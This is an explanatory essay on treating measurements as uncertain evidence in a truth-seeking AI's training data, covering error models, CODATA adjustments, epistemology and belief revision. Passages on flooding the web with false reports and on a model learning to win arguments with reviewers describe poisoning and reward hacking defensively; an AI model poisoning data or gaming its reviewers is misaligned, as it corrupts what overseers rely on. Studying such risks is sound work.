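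## How can a measurement count as evidence without being certain?

A model can learn a lot from a measurement without giving it a probability of 1. Statisticians usually treat only the instrument's reading as certain and infer the quantity itself from it. Physicists have used versions of this approach for nearly a century to agree on the values of constants. This approach allows a model to revise an old measurement, but only for kinds of error it can represent.

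### The reading and the true value

The simplest measurement model is

y = x + b + e

where y is the reading, x is the true value, b is the instrument's bias (its systematic error) and e is random noise. Only y is observed, and the other three are latent variables.

Suppose kitchen scales of a certain make typically have a bias of about 10 grams in either direction, and their noise is about 2 grams. If you weigh some flour n times on one of these scales, the uncertainty in its mass is

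√(10² + 2²/n)

The uncertainty is 10.2 grams after one reading and 10.0 grams after a thousand. If you left out b, the scale's constant error, you would calculate an uncertainty of 0.06 grams after a thousand readings. If you then put a 500-gram reference weight on the scale and it shows 520, the model can estimate that b is close to 20 grams and correct every earlier reading from that scale.

This also resolves the earlier conflict between two laboratories that measured a metal bar as 10.01 and 10.03 centimetres. Suppose that each laboratory states an uncertainty of 0.005. The gap of 0.02 is 2.8 times their combined uncertainty, so at least one of them probably has a bias, but nobody knows which. The model can estimate the size of the errors from the disagreement itself. A gap of 0.02 is typical of readings that are each uncertain by about 0.014, and the average of two such readings is 10.02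 ± 0.01. This compromise is twice as uncertain as either laboratory claimed to be. (With only two readings, the estimate of the error is rough.)

A similar calculation applies when a new reading arrives and the model already has an estimate. Richardson (2025), in *Learning with Confidence*, discusses the Kalman filter, a standard method for combining sensor readings. Richardson is also a co-author of the Scientist AI paper. The filter's rule is

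new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate)  
K = σ² / (σ² + r²)

where σ is the uncertainty of the old estimate and r is the uncertainty of the reading. If the packet suggests 500 ± 10 grams of flour and a poor scale with an uncertainty of 20 shows 520, then K is 0.2 and the new estimate is 504 ± 9. If r is zero, K is 1 and the reading simply replaces the old estimate. Recording a measurement as fact has the same effect. Richardson points out that such full-confidence updates are irreversible, because you can't work out the earlier belief from the new one.

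### Jeffrey's rule

Sometimes nobody can describe the instrument's errors, and an observer can only say how sure they are. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for this in 1965, using the example of something seen by candlelight:

new P(A) = P(A | E) × q + P(A | not E) × (1 − q)

E is what the observer may have seen, and q is its probability after they looked.

Suppose water has a 90% chance of being contaminated if a test strip turns blue in it and a 5% chance if the strip turns green. You look at the strip in poor light and are 80% sure it is blue rather than green. The chance of contamination is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 73%. If you had treated the strip as certainly blue, you would have got 90%.

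The rule holds only if whatever made E uncertain does not change the probability of A given E (Munk, Mead and Wood, 2022, *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*). If the light is poor because of a power cut that also shut down the water treatment plant, the 90% and 5% no longer apply.

A common objection is that the result can depend on the order of the updates. *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (2013) notes that this can happen when the two uncertain propositions depend on each other. The clearest case is looking at the same strip twice. If the first look makes you 80% sure of blue and the second 40%, the rule leaves you 40% sure of blue and 39% sure of contamination. In the opposite order, it leaves you 80% and 73% sure. Each update overrides the one before, which seems a poor way to treat two pieces of evidence.

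The reply is that "80% sure" is ambiguous. If it is your overall judgement, including everything you saw before, it should replace the earlier figure. If it describes only the latest look, you should record how strongly that look favours blue over green. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's method of virtual evidence does this with likelihood ratios. Suppose blue and green were equally likely at first. A look that would make you 80% sure of blue on its own has a ratio of 4 to 1, and one that would make you 40% sure has a ratio of 2 to 3. Multiplying the ratios gives 8 to 3, or 73% for blue, whichever look comes first. The chance of contamination is then 67%.

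The same ambiguity affects ordinary measurements. Munk and colleagues use the example of a ball that takes 0.5 ± 0.05 seconds to fall. This could mean that the true time is probably within 0.05 of 0.5, taking everything into account. It could also mean that the timer's readings typically differ from the true time by 0.05. If the height of the drop already led you to expect 0.45 ± 0.05 seconds, your final estimate should be 0.5 ± 0.05 under the first meaning and 0.475 ± 0.035 under the second. A dataset therefore needs to record which meaning applies. For a raw instrument reading, the second meaning normally applies, which also matches the formula y = x + b + e.

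### Allowing for a very bad reading

So far we have assumed that errors are roughly normal. Large errors are much more common under the heavy-tailed t-distribution that Bailey fitted to real measurements, often with ν around 2 or 3, than under a normal distribution.

| Error larger than | Normal | Student's t, ν = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 sigma | 4.6% | 18% |
| 5 sigma | 0.00006% | 3.8% |
| 10 sigma | practically zero | 1.0% |

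Suppose three laboratories report a compound's melting point as 134, 135 and 136 °C, and a fourth record says 153 because somebody swapped two digits. Each has a stated uncertainty of 1 °C. With normal errors, the best estimate is the plain average, 139.5 ± 0.5, which is far from all four values. With t-distributed errors, each reading gets a weight of

(ν + 1) / (ν + z²)

where z is its distance from the estimate, in units of its uncertainty. For ν = 2, a reading one unit away has a weight of 1, and the record of 153 has a weight of about 0.009. The most probable melting point is then 135.1. The model keeps the bad record but mostly ignores it, and if many later measurements came out near 153, the estimate would move there.

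Heavy tails also protect theories from a single bad reading. Suppose one theory predicts a reading exactly and another is off by 10 sigma. With normal errors, the reading favours the first theory by a factor of about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, which almost no later evidence could overcome. With the t-distribution, the factor is about 364, which is still strong evidence, but a few good measurements could reverse it.

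Past errors can be used to decide how much probability to give to values far from the measured one. In *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, Shlyakhter (1994) studied old physical measurements and population and energy forecasts, and recommended widening stated uncertainties by default safety factors based on past errors in the relevant field.

However, this method only works if fewer than half of the readings are bad. If one faulty thermometer produced three of the four records, with values of 152, 153 and 154, the correct value of 135 would be the outlier.

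### One fault behind three records

The same problem appears in the earlier example of a laboratory that the verified tier wrongly contradicts three times. The laboratory starts with a 90% chance of being reliable. A reliable laboratory answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and an unreliable one guesses. When the tier's records were treated as certain, the three conflicts reduced the laboratory's chance of being reliable to 0.9%.

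An obvious remedy is to give each record an independent 1% chance of being wrong. A reliable laboratory can then conflict with a record in two ways:

laboratory wrong, record right: 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495  
laboratory right, record wrong: 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095  
total chance of a conflict: 0.059

A guessing laboratory conflicts half the time, whether the record is right or wrong. The starting odds of 9 to 1 therefore become

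9 × (0.059 / 0.5)³ ≈ 0.0148

which is a probability of about 1.5%. Admitting that the records can be wrong has hardly helped. The reason is that three independent errors have a chance of only one in a million, so a guessing laboratory is a much better explanation.

Now add a 2% chance that a single fault, such as a bad calibration, spoiled all three records. Otherwise each still has its own 1% chance of error. The chance of three conflicts is

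if the laboratory is reliable: 0.02 × 0.95³ + 0.98 × 0.059³ ≈ 0.01715 + 0.00020 = 0.01735  
if it guesses: 0.5³ = 0.125

The odds that the laboratory is reliable become 9 × 0.01735 / 0.125, or about 1.25, which is still a 56% chance. Its next claim, on a question where the tier has no record, has a 75% chance of being true, compared with 50.4% when the tier was certain.

The chance of the fault itself also rises:

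fault and three conflicts: 0.02 × (0.9 × 0.95³ + 0.1 × 0.125) ≈ 0.0157  
three conflicts for any reason: 0.9 × 0.01735 + 0.1 × 0.125 ≈ 0.0281  
probability of the fault: 0.0157 / 0.0281 ≈ 56%

The two figures of 56% are close because the main alternatives are that the laboratory is reliable but its records are faulty, or that the laboratory is guessing but its records are sound.

More evidence can show whether the tier or the first laboratory is wrong. Suppose a second laboratory, with the same starting odds and independent errors, contradicts the tier on the same three questions. The fault is then about 99% likely, and the first laboratory's chance of being reliable rises to 97%. That chance would be 2% if the model allowed only for independent errors in the records. If the model treated the records as certain, the second laboratory's answers wouldn't raise the first's chance, and each laboratory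 would have a 0.9% chance of being reliable.

The model therefore has to represent causes that can introduce errors into many records at once. This requires provenance, a record of who made each measurement, with which instrument and calibration, and by which analysis. Without provenance, three records from one instrument look the same as three from separate instruments. Bengio and colleagues require a source, venue and time for every communication act, but their definition lists no such details for factual observations, so the records that most need provenance might lack it.

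### How physicists agree on constants

Metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, already handle conflicting measurements in a similar way. According to *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2018), the physicist Raymond Birge began the practice in 1929 with a review of 31 physical constants. He collected the best measurements of each constant and worked out a recommended value, a process physicists call an adjustment.

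For the speed of light, Birge had three main results, in kilometres per second: 299,796 ± 4, 299,790 ± 10 and 299,700 ± 30. The third clearly disagreed with the others, and Birge left it out, citing uncertainties in the theory behind it. He adopted the first because including the second would have changed the average very little. A weighted average of all three would have been about 299,794, slightly closer to today's value of 299,792.458.

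Birge combined results from six methods of measuring the Planck constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. The results agreed well, and their weighted average was 6.547 ± 0.008, in units of 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds. Today's value is 6.626, so Birge's was 1.2% too low, about ten times its stated error. The six methods were not independent, because they all relied on the charge of the electron. In one of them, the Planck constant varies as the charge to the power 5/3, so a 0.6% error in the charge, like the one in Millikan's value, shifts the result by 1%. That would explain most of the 1.2% difference. Birge had allowed for the stated uncertainty of the charge, but that uncertainty was too small.

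Modern adjustments use least squares, which finds all the constants together. It chooses the set of values that makes this sum as small as possible:

χ² = Σ [(measured value − predicted value) / uncertainty]²

A prediction may depend on several constants, so measuring one can help determine another. For repeated measurements of a single quantity with independent errors, the method reduces to an average that weights each result by 1/uncertainty².

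To test whether the results agree, physicists calculate the Birge ratio:

R = √(χ² / (N − M))

N is the number of measurements or other inputs, and M is the number of constants being determined. If the stated uncertainties are sound, R should be near 1. For the metal bar, each reading is 0.01 from the average, which is twice its stated uncertainty, so χ² is 2² + 2² = 8. With two readings and one length to determine, R is √8, or 2.8. Least squares alone would give the average an uncertainty of 0.0035. Multiplying this by 2.8 gives 0.01, the same answer as before.

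The international committee CODATA now carries out the official adjustments. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (Mohr, Newell and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2022 round, which used 133 inputs to determine 79 constants. At first χ² was 109.6 and R was 1.42. Chance alone would produce agreement this poor about once in 100,000 times. Eight of the inputs accounted for about 70% of χ².

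The committee kept those eight inputs and widened the uncertainties, multiplying those of the data on hydrogen and similar atoms by 1.7 and those of six inputs related to the fine-structure constant by 2.5. R fell to 0.90, and every input was then within two widened uncertainties of its predicted value, as CODATA has long required. The committee applied the same factor to all the data in a group, including results that had not been a problem, so that their relative weights stayed the same. It handled the disputed gravitational constant separately, with a factor of 3.9 for all 16 measurements.

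The calculation also includes covariances, which describe how much two inputs share their errors. For example, the binding energies of two carbon ions have a correlation of 0.997 because they depend on some of the same measured energies. Treating them as independent would count some of the evidence twice.

CODATA has replaced its recommended values every four years since 1998. In the 2022 round, it also dropped a 2011 measurement involving rubidium atoms, after the same group built a better version of the experiment and discovered errors it had missed. The new result was about 3 parts in a billion lower, or roughly two and a half times the old uncertainty. Nobody could correct the old value, so the new one replaced it.

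### Safe values or precise ones

Physicists have disagreed about whether to widen uncertainties. Grégis describes a debate at a 1970 conference, where the astrophysicist Peter Bender argued that a recommended value should be safe, meaning that later work is unlikely to prove it wrong. When two results conflict, Bender said, either the first is wrong, the second is wrong, or both uncertainties are too small. He said the reviewer should assign a probability to each possibility and average the results.

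Suppose there is a 30% chance that the first laboratory's measurement of the metal bar is wrong, a 30% chance that the second's is, and a 40% chance that both laboratories understated their errors. The average is then 10.02 ± 0.011. This is a Bayesian calculation with three latent explanations, much like the one for the laboratory and the tier.

The physicist Barry Taylor preferred precise values and called the widening of errors "an admission of defeat". He thought wide uncertainties hide conflicts between measurements that could help physicists find a mistake or even new physics. Most people don't need the last few decimal places, and the few who do would rather have a precise value that somebody can prove wrong.

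Grégis finds this reasonable for research, where there is time to correct errors, but less suitable for someone who has to decide today whether drinking water is toxic or an aircraft wing is strong enough. Grégis also thought in 2018 that CODATA still broadly followed Taylor. But the 2022 adjustment seems closer to Bender, because it kept conflicting data and widened the uncertainties.

An AI model does not have to make that choice, because it doesn't have to publish a single table. It can store each measurement with the uncertainty the laboratory reported, and keep its own estimate of how often such uncertainties are too small. A researcher could then use the reported uncertainties to see which results conflict, which would be hidden if the dataset stored only the widened ones. For a question about a dangerous dose, the model could use the wider range, because relying on the reported one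 would be unsafe.

### How well does this work?

The method depends on error rates that somebody has to estimate. The 2% chance of a shared fault was invented, and the result for the laboratory depends heavily on it:

| Initial chance of a shared fault | Laboratory reliable after three conflicts | Laboratory reliable after a second laboratory agrees with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 12% | 87% |
| 2% | 56% | 97% |
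| 10% | 86% | 98% |

After one laboratory's answers, the result depends heavily on the estimate of the fault. After a second laboratory answers, a fiftyfold difference in that estimate changes the result by only 11 percentage points. A rough estimate is therefore workable if independent evidence is likely to arrive, but a poor one may badly mislead a model that has only one source to compare with the tier.

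Many measurements also come without a usable uncertainty. In *Uncertainty*, Beauchemin and Staley (2026) compare historical measurements of the speed of light. Hippolyte Fizeau reported a value in 1849 with no uncertainty, although he had checked whether changes to the apparatus affected it. In 1876 Alfred Cornu reported 300,400 ± 300 km/s after a long study of possible errors. But the 300 was the 0.1% precision he had aimed for, which he justified by arguing that each error was small enough to allow it. His value was about 600 km/s too high. A model that treated every "±" the same way would misinterpret Cornu's, and it would have to estimate an uncertainty for Fizeau's result from similar experiments.

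Errors that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. Heavy tails allow for surprisingly large errors, but they don't show which records share a cause. When current from a railway disturbed the magnets of a particle collider, for example, nobody would have thought to group the data by train timetable. And if every instrument has the same bias b, then in the formula y = x + b + e, raising x by 20 and lowering b by 20 leaves every reading unchanged. The model therefore still needs an outside check or prior knowledge of the bias.

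Allowing for false records also requires more computation. A thousand records that may each be true or false have 2<sup>1,000</sup> possible combinations, so a model can't examine them all. Least squares avoids this problem by assuming roughly normal errors, and even a large CODATA adjustment has only 133 inputs. More flexible models need approximate methods, such as randomly sampling possible explanations. Scientist AI already needs such methods, because exact Bayesian inference is infeasible for it even when the records are treated as certain. Shared causes can make the search easier, since one cause, such as "this scale read 20 grams high all week", may explain a thousand records.

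### What Scientist AI could adopt

Most of this would fit into Scientist AI without changing its basic mathematics. In the causal models that Bengio and colleagues use, each variable depends on other variables, called its parents, and on random noise. A scale's reading could have the flour's mass and the scale's condition as parents. If the same scale produced a thousand readings, its condition would be a parent of them all, and the model would represent a shared fault that way. The framework's variables are all true-or-false statements, so it would represent the mass with statements such as "the flour weighs between 499 and 501 grams".

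The developers would need to change what they put into the dataset:

1. A record would state the reading, as on the lower rungs of the earlier ladder from a display to a drug, and the quantity would be latent.
2. The Explainer, which must already include the truth of any claim in a communication act, would also have to include the measured quantity and the condition of the instrument.
3. Factual observations would carry provenance, including the instrument, the calibration and the analysis.

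The posterior P<sub>0</sub>(· | D<sub>n</sub>) would have the same form. The assumption that only true things are observed would also remain, but it would now be about what the display showed, which makes it much safer.

Jeffrey's rule fits less well. The dataset is a list of statements taken as true, so it has no place for a record that is 99% likely. Munk and colleagues also show that the rule can conflict with the model it is meant to update. Virtual evidence avoids both problems because it adds a statement of what somebody observed, such as "instrument 7 returned 135 on 3 May", and specifies how likely that reading would be if the melting point were 135 or 153.

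An easier option would be to give doubtful records less influence during training. Richardson notes that the number of times an example appears in a training set already acts as a measure of confidence in it, whether or not the developers intended this. But reducing every record's weight equally wouldn't help with a broken scale, since its thousand readings would still have more influence than the few correct ones.

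When an archive has kept only a processed result, the model could treat the analyst and the software as part of the instrument. The record would then be "This laboratory's analysis gave 135 °C", and the melting point would be a latent variable. The model would allow for a larger possible bias because more steps could have gone wrong.

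## Does a truthful model need facts it cannot doubt?

A truthful model probably doesn't need facts it cannot doubt. It does need some facts that are hard to overturn, because otherwise popular errors and deliberate lies could gradually displace them. But very high confidence gives most of that protection and still leaves room for correction. In the 1930s, members of the Vienna Circle, a group that wanted philosophy to follow science, argued over a version of this question when they disagreed about whether science rests on statements that nobody could ever have reason to withdraw.

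### Where do the reasons stop?

Suppose you believe a bag of flour weighs 500 grams because the kitchen scale shows 500. You trust the scale because it gave the correct reading for a reference weight, and you trust the reference weight because its manufacturer compared it with a better one. Each reason seems to depend on a further reason.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* calls this the regress argument. The chain of reasons could go on forever, but no finite person could complete it. It could loop back to its start, but then you would be assuming what you wanted to justify. Foundationalists conclude that it must end in beliefs that need no support from other beliefs. Coherentists reply that the chain is the wrong picture, because beliefs get their justification from fitting together as a system. (A sceptic could also conclude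 that nobody is justified in believing anything, so the argument only works if you rule that out.)

For weights, the chain ends in the definition of the kilogram. No experiment can show that definition to be wrong, but you can't learn anything about flour from it. A laboratory has to run an experiment to get from the definition to an actual piece of metal, and the experiment can go wrong. The encyclopedia describes a similar problem for beliefs in general. Some, such as "I exist", can't be false if you believe them, but there are too few of them to support much else.

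Moritz Schlick, the founder of the Vienna Circle, thought that some statements were both certain and informative. In *The Foundation of Knowledge* (1934), which he wrote partly to argue against other members of the Circle, his example is "Here now blue", said while looking at something blue. You can understand "here" and "now" only by attending to what the words point at, and in doing so you also check the statement. Schlick concluded that you can't understand such a statement and still wonder whether it is true.

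He then imagined that all books and teachers agreed with one another but contradicted much of what he saw himself. He wrote that he would keep his own observations and treat everyone else as dreaming. This is the most appealing form of the foundationalist case, and we can easily imagine a model in the same position, with reliable instruments and an internet full of falsehoods.

But Schlick conceded that the certainty he described is lost once the observation is written down, because "here" and "now" no longer refer to anything on paper. You could write "M. S. perceived blue" with a date and place instead, but that is a different statement, and a lie, a misprint or a hallucination could make it false. Schlick therefore counted every written record as a hypothesis. A training set contains only records, so his argument doesn't support treating any of them as certain.

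### Rebuilding the ship

Otto Neurath, another member of the Circle, thought no statement was beyond doubt. In *Protocol Sentences*, Neurath (1932) compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never put it in dry dock. They can replace any plank, but only while the others keep the ship afloat.

Neurath argued mainly against his colleague Rudolf Carnap's claim that the observation reports at the base of science need no verification. He imagined a scholar called Kalon who can write with both hands at once. With his left hand Kalon writes that he saw only a table in the room, and with his right that he saw only a bird. Science can't keep both reports, so it must reject at least one, even if nobody can tell which.

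Neurath imagined a sorting machine for sentences, whose gears are the laws and facts that science already accepts. If a new sentence contradicts them, a bell rings, and somebody must either replace the sentence or rebuild the machine. It makes no difference whose sentence it is. People defend their own observations more stubbornly than other people's, but Neurath considered this a historical accident.

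Schlick objected that this gives no sensible way to choose what to discard. If the rule is to change as little as possible, we will usually side with the majority. He argued that we trust a report because of its origin, which we understand from knowing how people come to make such reports, and not because many people agree with it. This seems right, and it is a good reason to record the provenance of measurements, but it doesn't require any of them to be certain.

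In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars later questioned the idea that an observation can justify itself, which he called the Myth of the Given. Someone who says "This is green" may respond to colour as reliably as a thermometer responds to heat, but for Sellars that is not yet knowledge. The speaker must also know a general fact about the world, that such remarks are a reliable sign of green things in normal light.

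This seems to start a new regress, since people would need earlier observations to learn that general fact. Sellars answered that the earlier episodes didn't have to count as knowledge at the time. A child can first learn to say "green" in the right circumstances and later remember those occasions as evidence. He accepted that other claims rest on observation reports, but added that the reports also rest on other claims. He thought science is rational because it corrects itself and "can put any claim in jeopardy, though not *all* at once".

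Quine (1951) made the most sweeping version of the argument in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, extending Duhem's point about experiments in physics to all our beliefs. When something unexpected happens, we can choose which beliefs to change. We could keep any belief by changing enough of the others, if necessary by claiming to have hallucinated. Quine also held that any belief can be revised, including the laws of logic. In practice we change our beliefs as little as possible. A surprise on Elm Street might change your mind about whether there are brick houses there, but not about physics. People now call this picture the web of belief.

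The model in the earlier melting-point example used this freedom when it inferred a second crystal form rather than give up a false record.

### Two clocks that agree

The main objection to relying on coherence alone is that a false story can also be coherent. Schlick pointed out that a carefully written fairy tale contains no contradictions, so a strict coherentist would have to consider it as true as a chemistry textbook.

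*Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) retells a story metrologists use to make a similar point. A retired ship's captain in Zanzibar fires a gun every day at noon. He sets his watch by the clock in the watchmaker's window, and the watchmaker sets that clock by the captain's gun. If this arrangement loses a minute a week, the watch and the clock will both be 52 minutes slow after a year, but they will still agree. Asking the neighbours won't help if they also set their watches by the gun, but a single radio time signal would reveal the error.

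Coherence also doesn't tell them what to do when they disagree. Suppose the gun goes off when the watchmaker's clock shows 12:08. The watchmaker could set the clock back to 12:00, split the difference at 12:04, or decide that the gun no longer marks noon, perhaps because the captain has stopped firing it at a fixed time. Any of these would remove the conflict.

In the 1930s, measurements of the speed of light agreed with one another but converged on a value 17 km/s too low. Isaac describes how radar helped to expose the error. Radar systems calculated distance from the time a signal took to return, so they needed the speed of light. During the Second World War, engineers working on Oboe, a British system for guiding bombers, noticed a consistent discrepancy that mostly disappeared when they used a higher speed, 299,787.6 km/s.

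Carl Aslakson then found a similar mismatch between distances from Shoran, an American system, and distances from ground surveys. After checking for other causes, he calculated that a speed of light of 299,792.4 km/s would make them agree. Mary Jane Camplair's separate analysis for the Army Map Service implied 299,792.3 km/s. Both are within 0.2 km/s of today's value.

Isaac gives much of the credit to precision, because Shoran's readings were consistent enough for a small mismatch to stand out. But the mistaken value had also looked precise, since the 1935 result was based on almost 3,000 readings. Shoran's precision revealed the error only once somebody compared the radar readings with distances on the ground.

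Agreement is still worth something if the sources are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes a dispute over how much. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story can make it highly probable, as long as each has a little credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that they don't need any. For independent witnesses, the calculation is

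odds after the reports = odds before × r<sub>1</sub> × r<sub>2</sub> × … × r<sub>n</sub>

where r is how many times more likely a witness is to tell the story if it is true than if it is false. A witness with no credibility has an r of 1, and multiplying by 1 any number of times changes nothing. If r is 1.5, ten witnesses multiply the odds by about 58, which raises a probability of 1% to 37%. So Lewis was right, at least under these definitions. (Michael Huemer, who published the first argument of this kind in 1997, has since questioned whether they capture independence and lack of credibility properly.)

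### Starting from an imperfect standard

If agreement between beliefs can increase their credibility but can't create it, some beliefs need credibility of their own, though they don't have to be certain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes strong, modest and weak foundationalism. In the strong form, the starting beliefs can't be mistaken. In the modest form they can be, but they are normally credible enough to count as knowledge without further support. In the weak form they have only a little credibility and need other beliefs to agree with them. A reading from a well-tested thermometer fits the modest form, and one from an untested thermometer fits the weak form.

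Hasok Chang adds an account of how the starting points improve. In what he calls epistemic iteration, scientists repeatedly correct provisional standards, which is how they improved the thermometer. Chang presents this as an alternative to both camps, and *Scientific Progress* (2007) is subtitled *Beyond Foundationalism and Coherentism*.

In timekeeping, for example, the standard for centuries was the rotation of the Earth, and people adjusted their clocks to match it. By the 1930s the best quartz clocks were steady enough to show that the Earth's rotation speeds up and slows down slightly over the year. Since 1967 the second has been defined using caesium atoms, and timekeepers now use atomic clocks to measure irregularities in the Earth's rotation.

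Quartz clocks could reveal irregularities in the Earth's rotation even though people had used that rotation to set them, because a quartz clock takes only its average rate from the Earth. From one day to the next it runs on the vibrations of a crystal, so it doesn't copy the Earth's irregularities. When several such clocks agreed with one another and all differed from the Earth in the same way, the Earth's rotation was probably irregular. In Zanzibar, by contrast, the captain's and the watchmaker's timepieces are reset by each other every day, so neither can reveal the other's error.

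In *Iterative Explication*, Elgin extends Chang's idea from measurements to concepts, with each version improving on the last and preparing for the next. But nothing guarantees that the improvements will continue. Granados Mateo notes that Regnault, who compared thermometers of the same type in the 1840s, could always have varied something else and had to judge when the agreement was good enough.

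### Fixed and revisable facts in a trained model

One argument for giving a model facts it can't doubt is that anyone with a language model can now produce a million pages repeating the same falsehood. If the model treats a measurement as fixed, no number of those pages can override it. An attacker would have to get a false record past the people who maintain the verified tier, which is easier to guard than the whole web.

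Fixed facts also give training a definite target. The Scientist AI paper calls for such a target so that the model learns what "true" means. If a model could contest its reference answers during training, it might learn to win arguments with reviewers instead of giving the right answers. A model can also be wrong when it disagrees with a good measurement, and treating the measurement as fixed keeps the model's mistake from overriding it.

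The case for revisable facts is that some records will be false whatever the developers do, and a model that can't doubt them can't correct the resulting errors. This also weakens the argument about attackers, because once a forged measurement is accepted, no honest correction can remove it.

A training target can be definite and still open to revision, since a model can be trained to match a probability of 99.5% as well as one of 100%. Developers can also keep the records unchanged during a training run and revise them before the next, so that the model's outputs can't lead reviewers to change the records partway through.

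That leaves the danger that many false reports will wear down a true measurement.

### How many false reports would it take?

Suppose a measurement is correct, but a model is given a series of false reports that contradict it. The model treats the reports as independent, and each as twice as likely to appear if the measurement is wrong as if it is right. Each report therefore halves the model's odds that the measurement is right.

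| Confidence at the start | After 10 false reports | After 20 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 49% | 0.1% | practically zero |
| 99.9999% | 99.9% | 49% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

High confidence alone therefore gives little protection. Cutting the initial doubt to a thousandth only makes the attacker write ten more reports.

The weak point is the assumption that the reports are independent. Let c be the probability that somebody would have flooded the web with these reports even if the measurement were right, for example to sell a product. The reports then have a probability of at least c if the measurement is right, and at most 1 if it is wrong. So

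P(reports | measurement wrong) / P(reports | measurement right) ≤ 1/c

If c is 1%, reports can lower the odds by a factor of at most 100, however many there are. A model that starts at 99.9% confidence will never fall below about 91%, and one that starts at 99.9999% will never fall below 99.99%. Allowing for c in testimony is the same remedy as allowing for a shared fault in measurements.

The limit has a drawback, because it also applies to true reports. If the measurement is wrong and the only evidence against it is a large number of ordinary web pages, the first model will still assign at least a 91% probability that it is correct. But the probability it assigns to an error will have risen from 1 in 1,000 to as much as 1 in 11, which is a good reason to measure again. A new measurement supervised by the developers is much harder to fake, so its c is much smaller and it can lower the model's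 confidence further, as results from the five independent laboratories did in the earlier melting-point example.

High but finite confidence therefore seems to offer most of the benefits of both, provided the model can recognise when many reports may come from one source. If it can't, fixed facts are safer against large numbers of false reports, though no better against errors already among those facts.

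Developers also need to choose the starting confidence, which they can do by checking a sample. *VERDICT* (2026) did this for software that converts pictures of chemical structures into text. A chemist checked 200 labels from its most trusted tier, called "gold", without knowing which tier they came from. The chemist judged 99.5% correct, compared with 95.8% in the next tier. With one error in 200, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 0.1% to 3%. That supports strong trust in a gold label, but it doesn't justify putting the chance of error as low as one in a million.

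### Ranking beliefs by how hard they are to give up

Belief revision theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out in 1985, describes how to change a set of beliefs without using probabilities. Each belief has a degree of entrenchment, which is how reluctant the reasoner is to give it up. When a new statement contradicts the set, the reasoner gives up the less entrenched of the beliefs that conflict with it.

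Two rules show how the ranking works:

if p implies q, then q is at least as entrenched as p  
only logical truths have the highest rank

The first rule holds because giving up q forces you to give up p as well. If you stop believing that a compound is solid at 140 °C (q), you can't go on believing that it melts at 153 °C (p). The second rule leaves every measurement open to revision, however high it ranks.

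Suppose a model believes that compound C melts at 153 °C and that the sample in a dish is pure C. It then learns that the sample was liquid at 140 °C, so it must give up one of its two earlier beliefs. If the melting point comes from the verified tier and the purity is only a supplier's claim, the model will conclude that the sample was impure.

Ten more samples from ten other suppliers wouldn't change this, because the theory compares ranks instead of adding them up, so one highly entrenched belief can outlast any number of weaker ones. This protects a measurement very well against false reports, but it also blocks good evidence that doesn't rank high enough. A developer could let only another verified measurement overturn a verified measurement.

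In the standard theory, any new statement can force a change, because the reasoner always accepts the newest information. An attacker could exploit this by making the last statement, so a model would need one of the later variants that allow it to reject new statements. The person or program using the theory chooses the ranking, and so effectively decides what can change. The theory describes the beliefs before and after a revision but doesn't record the changes, so developers would have to log what the model gave up and why.

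### Withdrawing one measurement

Truth maintenance systems keep that kind of record. Jon Doyle described the first well-known one in 1979, a program that stores each statement with the reasons for it. A statement is "in" if it currently has good support and "out" if it doesn't. When somebody withdraws a measurement, the program checks the statements that depend on it, directly or indirectly, and marks as "out" any that have lost their support.

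Here are five statements about the compound, whose true melting point is 135 °C:

| Statement | Reason | After withdrawing statement 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compound C melts at 153 °C | Measurement | Out |
| 2. Up to 40 grams of C dissolve in a litre of water | Measurement | In |
| 3. C is solid at 140 °C | Statement 1 | Out |
| 4. C can go through a drying oven at 140 °C without melting | Statement 3 | Out |
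| 5. One gram of C dissolves in a 250-millilitre glass of water | Statement 2 | In |

The program withdraws only the statements that depended on the melting point. If statement 3 had a second, independent reason, it would stay, and so would statement 4. The program also ignores circular support, so it would not accept the captain's gun and the watchmaker's clock as reasons for each other. In this respect it is foundationalist, although its foundations can be withdrawn.

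In 1986 Johan de Kleer introduced a version that labels each statement with the sets of assumptions that would support it. Statement 4 would have the label {1} and statement 5 the label {2}. The program can compare what follows with and without the disputed melting point, without first choosing between them. If a set of assumptions leads to a contradiction, the program records that they can't all be true.

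The program can use a contradiction to identify which assumptions to suspect, but not which one is false. Finding and removing the false one usually takes outside evidence, such as a failed calibration, and a person or another program with permission to withdraw the measurement. The system keeps an unusually good record of the change, because statements that are "out" stay in it with their reasons. They can return if somebody restores the measurement, and anyone can see why they are out.

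For a language model, such a system would manage the dataset and not the trained network, which doesn't store its reasons in this form. Developers would still have to retrain the model or give it each statement's current status when it answers. They would also have to record what each statement depends on. Scientific evidence is rarely as tidy as the example, since a trial may only partly support a conclusion, and a basic truth maintenance system can only mark a statement "in" or "out".

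### Reviewing the reference answers

Neither method finds false measurements unless something conflicts with them. One way to look for conflicts is to let models challenge the reference answers. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tried this in *DeepFact* after discovering how unreliable expert answers could be.

The researchers asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports on subjects in which the specialists had published. They hid 143 claims with known labels among the rest, including 120 with a planted error. The experts labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Marking them all as unsupported would have scored about 84%, so the experts were evidently too willing to accept false claims.

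The researchers then introduced a procedure called Audit-then-Score. A model that disagrees with a reference answer must submit its own answer with evidence. An auditor compares the evidence for both answers and accepts the one with stronger support. The model gets its score after the auditor decides. After three rounds of audits with increasingly capable systems, the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims had risen to 90.9%.

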